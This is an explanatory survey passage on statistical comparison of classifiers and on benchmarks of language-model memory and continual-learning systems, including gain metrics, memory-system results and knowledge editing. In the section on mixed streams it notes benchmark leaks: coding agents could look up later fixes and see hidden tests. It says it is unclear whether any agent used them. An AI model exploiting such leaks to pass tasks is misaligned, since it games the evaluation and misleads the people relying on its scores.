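A version for many datasets averages the differences for every pair of datasets and checks how many of these averages fall in each of the three regions. It repeats this with many random weightings of the datasets, to reflect uncertainty about how common each kind is. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues applied it to ROCKET and InceptionTime, a deep network for time series, on the same 108 datasets. ROCKET had a 77.7% probability of being meaningfully better, and the two had a 17.3% probability of being equivalent. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.15. The probabilities are more useful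 than the p-value to someone choosing between the two, although 77.7% falls short of the 95% that Benavoli and colleagues use for a firm decision.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no width is uniquely correct for the region of practical equivalence. One point is a common choice for classifiers, but in continual learning it would suit only some benchmarks. On Split MNIST, where good methods score above 98%, a point is more than half of the remaining errors, while on a stream where scores vary by five points between task orders it means very little. The researcher should choose the width based on how much a gain matters in use, and should do so before seeing the scores.

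### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two methods are equivalent, or that the experiment was too small to separate them. In Demšar's C4.5 example, one version's average rank lies between those of a better group and a worse group, and the test finds no significant difference between it and either group. Demšar says the data are insufficient for any conclusion about this version, so it would be a mistake to say it belongs to both groups.

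Benavoli and colleagues counted how often a non-significant result reflects practical equivalence and how often it is inconclusive. They compared five classifiers in pairs on each of 54 datasets, and 341 of the 540 comparisons were not significant. In 74 of these, the Bayesian analysis found practical equivalence with more than 95% probability. In the other 267, the analysis was inconclusive. Of the 74, 40 came from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of the same tree. Without that pair, only 34 of 291 non-significant results were clear cases of equivalence.

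Papers sometimes claim that a method using fewer resources matches the best one because the difference between them is not significant. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that, with a correction for multiple comparisons, a researcher can make a non-significant difference more likely by adding competitors to the table. With five datasets, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach 0.05 even without a correction, so the new method will never be significantly worse than the best one, however badly it does.

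## Does the same problem arise for language-model systems that learn during use?

Language-model systems can also learn from a stream. A coding assistant that works on one project for months could remember where the tests are, and a customer-service agent could remember which answers turned out to be wrong. Papers on such systems usually support their claims by comparing methods on a few benchmarks, and the results depend on many of the same choices as in image classification.

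The simplest system keeps all earlier problems, answers and feedback in the model's context, the text the model reads before answering. It loses nothing until this record outgrows the context window, but the model has to process the whole record again for every new problem. Other systems let the model write notes and read only those. Retrieval systems such as Mem0 extract short facts from each problem, store them, and add only the most relevant ones to the context. These methods don't change the model's weights, so new learning can't overwrite the knowledge stored there, though an outdated note can still mislead the model. Some systems do change the weights, by fine-tuning the model on its own experience or by knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to insert a new fact.

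### A strong model can look like a good learner

A language model starts with a lot of knowledge, so a high score need not come from learning during use. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), models without memory tried each of 97 tasks four times. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40 tasks at least once, and Mistral Large solved 13. A learning system built on Mistral Large would have to more than triple that model's score to match Sonnet 5 without memory.

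*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends two controls. The first runs the same system with its memory erased before each problem. The second gives the model its full history as plain text, to check whether the memory method adds anything beyond the extra text. Even with the first control, the cause of a gain remains unclear if the system keeps a conversation history, files and a separate memory at the same time.

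*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six tasks designed so that experience should help and general knowledge should not be enough. Each task is a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that the system can discover. Two or three domain experts reviewed each task.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
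| Fixing bugs in code | 19 | Where the code and tests are | A switch to another project |
| Querying a database | 40 | Table layout and data formats | A migration halfway through |
| Poker | 120 | The habits of three opponents | The opponent |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates of products and stores | Which store's data are visible |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels transmitters use | Which transmitters are active |
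| Patient survival | 20 | Which factors predict survival | Which factors each study measures |

In the last three tasks, the hidden structure stays the same and only the visible data change. In poker and in the database task, some of what the system learned becomes wrong. In the database task, for example, the migration adds a new price column and leaves the outdated one in place. The benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named CL-bench from Tencent and Fudan University, which tests whether a model can reason with new knowledge supplied in its context (Epoch AI, *CL-bench*).

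### Gain and normalised gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated history and once with a reset before every problem. The gain is the difference in average reward:

gain = r_history − r_reset

Tasks have different reward scales, so they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_history − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

If the maximum reward is 1, a system that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 has a normalised gain of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A system that goes from 0.6 to 0.75 has the same normalised gain, 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. By this measure they learned equally well, but anyone choosing between them would want the one that reaches 0.75.

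A system can have a high gain and still earn a very poor reward. On the patient-survival task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems in the study and the lowest reward. Its score rose from −1.58 with resets to −0.78 with its notes, but that is still worse than the 0 it would have scored by giving every group of patients the same average survival rate.

For this reason, Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward. It uses the reward of GPT-5.4 with resets as the reference for every system, in place of r_reset.

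### Does plain context beat dedicated memory?

The table gives both scores, averaged over the six tasks, with 95% intervals for the gain. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that summarise their history when it gets long. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem.

| Model | System | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost per full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
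| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (one run) | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
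| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain context | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain context | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | 15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context has the highest gain, but its lead over a GPT-5.4 system combines the effects of the model and the memory, so a fair test compares systems that use the same model. In such comparisons, plain context outperformed the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the notepad was ahead. Plain context also outperformed ACE and tied with Mem0.

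The tie hides large differences between tasks. The normalised gains of the two GPT-5.4 systems, calculated from the task totals that Asawa and colleagues report, are:

| Task | Plain context (%) | Mem0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in code | 7.2 | 27.4 |
| Querying a database | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| Poker | −3.8 | −1.6 |
| Sales forecasts | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| Radio monitoring | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Patient survival | −1.6 | −2.8 |

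Mem0 and plain context each led on three tasks. Mem0 did well where a few facts about a project or database were enough, and plain context did well where the answer depended on many past measurements. This explanation fits the four tasks with sizeable gaps between the two systems, but four tasks are too few to test it.

The tie also depends on the baseline. Without any history, the same model should do about equally well in either system. But on poker, GPT-5.4 with resets won 134 big blinds (the unit of the bets) over the 120 hands in the plain-context system and 90 in the Mem0 system. Across the five GPT-5.4 systems, the baseline ranged from 65 to 142. Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once, and the table's intervals don't include variation between baseline runs. If Mem0's low baselines were due to chance, they inflated its gain. Measured against the common reference, plain context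 gains 20.1% and Mem0 15.1%, with overlapping intervals.

### What six tasks can establish

The intervals come from up to five repeated runs of the same tasks, so, like the spread over random seeds, they are weak evidence about other tasks. Across the six tasks in the table above, the difference between Mem0 and plain context has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so its average has a standard error of about 6. Two systems whose difference varied this much would need to be about 15 points apart on average for six tasks to separate them reliably, and the whole table spans only 19 points. As the previous section showed, a Wilcoxon test on six tasks reaches the 5% level only if one system wins on all of them.

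The benchmark still supports narrower claims. Every system in the table missed most of the possible improvement. Higher spending did not reliably lead to more learning, since ACE cost the most and had one of the smallest gains.

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original 12 systems, although the company's other leaderboards already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The averages on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard also differ slightly from those in the paper. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a normalised gain of 22.4% and plain context 18.9%, a small lead for Mem0 where the paper reported a tie.

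### Did the memory systems' earlier wins carry over?

The papers that introduced memory systems reported good results. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, on a wider range of tasks. Its 11 datasets cover conversation, law and academic writing, with short and long inputs and outputs. Each system first receives a log of earlier tasks with feedback from a simulated user, such as a complaint about an answer, and then tries new tasks.

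None of the three systems consistently beat plain retrieval, which stores the raw text of earlier sessions and looks up the passages most similar to the new question. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did better with no memory.

Ai and colleagues traced the contradiction to the choice of datasets. Earlier researchers had tested memory systems only on reading comprehension, where the model finds a short answer in a long text. On Locomo, one such dataset, the memory systems again beat simple keyword retrieval. Their designers built them to summarise and organise long texts, and that skill didn't carry over to learning from feedback.

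The experiments mostly used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a language model wrote the feedback. Ai and colleagues also rescaled the scores on each dataset by the best and worst results among the tested systems, so adding a system could change the averages of the others. These limits make the exact ranking of the systems uncertain, but they hardly explain why the same software ranked first on Locomo and not elsewhere.

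### Newer models and a newer memory

Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on three benchmarks: the six tasks from Asawa and colleagues, five writing tasks from MemoryBench, and MemoryArena, which includes travel planning, shopping and web search. Their method, ReHarness, writes a short lesson after each problem, and a second step rewrites any lesson that a later problem shows to be misleading. In one example, the system had learned to always read a particular price column. After a migration moved the correct prices, it changed the lesson to "check every column that looks like a price".

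The average normalised gains over the three models, in per cent, were:

| System | Continual Learning Bench | MemoryBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Full history in context | 24.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |
| Five most similar past problems in context | 20.8 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| ReHarness | 25.6 | 10.7 | 35.7 |

Full history beat Mem0 by ten points on the first benchmark and was ahead with all three models. On the other two benchmarks, the systems were within 1.5 points of each other. The main result from Asawa and colleagues therefore held with newer models on their own tasks but mostly disappeared elsewhere. Full history can also seriously harm performance. In MemoryArena's web searches, Claude Opus 4.8 had a normalised gain of −82% with its full history.

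ReHarness had the highest gain, alone or tied, in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, so a dedicated memory can beat plain context. Xiao and colleagues found a significant lead over full history (p = 0.043) after correcting for multiple comparisons, but they counted every run of a task as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Averaged over models and runs, ReHarness was ahead on 12 of the 16 tasks. A Wilcoxon test with tasks as the unit gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the seven systems in the comparison.

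Which memory system works best also seems to depend on the model and the software around it. *SCLATE* (2026) compared memory systems in two agent programs with built-in memory. Adding a separate memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations, and no system was best for every model.

### Mixed and longer streams

Continual Learning Bench gives each task its own stream, so the full history contains only problems of the current kind. A deployed agent might instead get a database question, then a poker hand, then a bug report. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mixed stream by shuffling the six tasks together with 97 banking conversations, while keeping the order of problems within each task. They ran four models on five such streams each.

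With one shared history, the average normalised gain was only 1.5%. It rose to 22.2% when the researchers added a router, a language model that reads each new problem and assigns it to one of several separate histories. The router had no task labels, but in 91% of cases it grouped a task's problems as the researchers would have by hand. In effect, it restored the separate streams of the original benchmark, and plain context worked again.

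Some of this difference may arise because the routed system could keep more history in total. The shared history was limited to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and the system deleted the oldest messages beyond that. Each of the router's histories had its own 100,000-token limit.

A further version also let the router choose among five kinds of memory, and its gain was 28.0%. Philip and colleagues had selected those five kinds while developing the system on Continual Learning Bench, and three of them are statistical models whose descriptions closely match the sales, survival and radio tasks. They froze the system before the final runs but tested it on the same tasks, so the extra six points may not carry over to new kinds of work.

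Philip and colleagues also found two flaws in the released benchmark. In the sales task, files that an agent saved remained available on later problems, which gave every system an extra memory. In the coding task, the agent could look up later fixes in the project's version history and see tests meant to be hidden. Philip and colleagues removed both flaws and warn that their scores on these tasks are not strictly comparable with the original ones. It is unclear whether any agent used the leaks.

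Plain context also becomes expensive on long streams. For Claude Opus 5, a run of the mixed stream cost $914 with one shared history and $162 with no memory. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) therefore argues that plain context can't count as the best mechanism on long transcripts, because the record that stores useful knowledge also makes every later answer more expensive. Dedicated memories can also fail over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but performance eventually fell below that of a system with no memory. A benchmark of 12 to 120 problems per task could miss either effect.

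### Which experience to train on

A system that updates its weights has to choose what to train on. In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing, with unusually good controls. They used two pools of recorded successful actions, API and Generic, from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Each selection rule picked 256 different records from a pool, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, trained on them three times.

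The researchers trained 288 copies of the model. Every rule used the same eight sets of starting weights and the same number of updates, so the researchers could compare rules using pairs of copies that differed only in the choice of records.

The main rule ranks records by gradient. It checks whether training on a record would push the weights in the same direction as training on 40 example actions from the kinds of chores used in the test. The baselines were random choice and a rule that takes the actions the model found least likely. In one version of the experiment, the rules could choose freely. In the other, quotas fixed how many records came from each kind of task and action. The success rates on 128 test tasks, in per cent, were:

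| Rule | API, free choice | API, quotas | Generic, free choice | Generic, quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.2 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Least likely actions | 77.3 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.4 |
| Gradient | 81.4 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 71.9 |

Without any training, the model succeeded on 67.2% of the tasks, so free random choice from the Generic pool taught it nothing useful.

With free choice, the gradient rule beat random choice by 8.3 points in one pool and 6.0 in the other, and it was ahead for all eight sets of starting weights in both. With quotas, its lead in the API pool disappeared. Quotas improved random choice, and a researcher could easily use them without a special ranking rule. The gradient rule's best results beat random choice with quotas by 4.1 and 4.5 points. The gradient rule also used 40 examples that indicated which chores mattered, information that random choice lacked.

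On 128 further tasks, the lead over free random choice was 5.0 points for the API pool and 9.1 for the Generic pool. The gain held on new tasks, but a different pool now had the larger gain. All these results come from one model and one environment. Each model trained only once, so the study can't show whether the rule helps over repeated rounds of learning.

### Knowledge editing against fine-tuning

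Papers on knowledge editing often find that plain fine-tuning does badly compared with a new method. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) retested this for unstructured knowledge, meaning free text instead of single facts. On two language models, the best version of fine-tuning beat every specialised editing method on all but one measure. The paper suggests that earlier studies used poor settings for fine-tuning, much as early papers on continual learning compared their methods with a poorly tuned baseline. But fine-tuning did well only with carefully chosen settings, so the result may not hold for other settings on other data.

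*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after another. On the same facts and prompts, editing carried over to reworded questions much better than fine-tuning with a limit on side effects. After 500 edits, the model scored 76.2 on a set of general tests, compared with 76.3 before. The two studies differ in the kind of model, the kind of knowledge and the version of fine-tuning, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

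Results for language models also depend on the benchmark. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that established editing methods often score above 90 on the two usual benchmarks but do much worse on a new one that tests a wider range of related knowledge. AlphaEdit, one of these methods, had scored 99.6 on a standard benchmark. The paper's own editing method did best on the new benchmark, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed the method and the benchmark around the same idea.

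Edits can also fade when the model keeps learning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested this by editing facts into several models and then fine-tuning them on other data. The edits worked less well afterwards in all but four configurations. Testing the edits only before fine-tuning would miss this loss.
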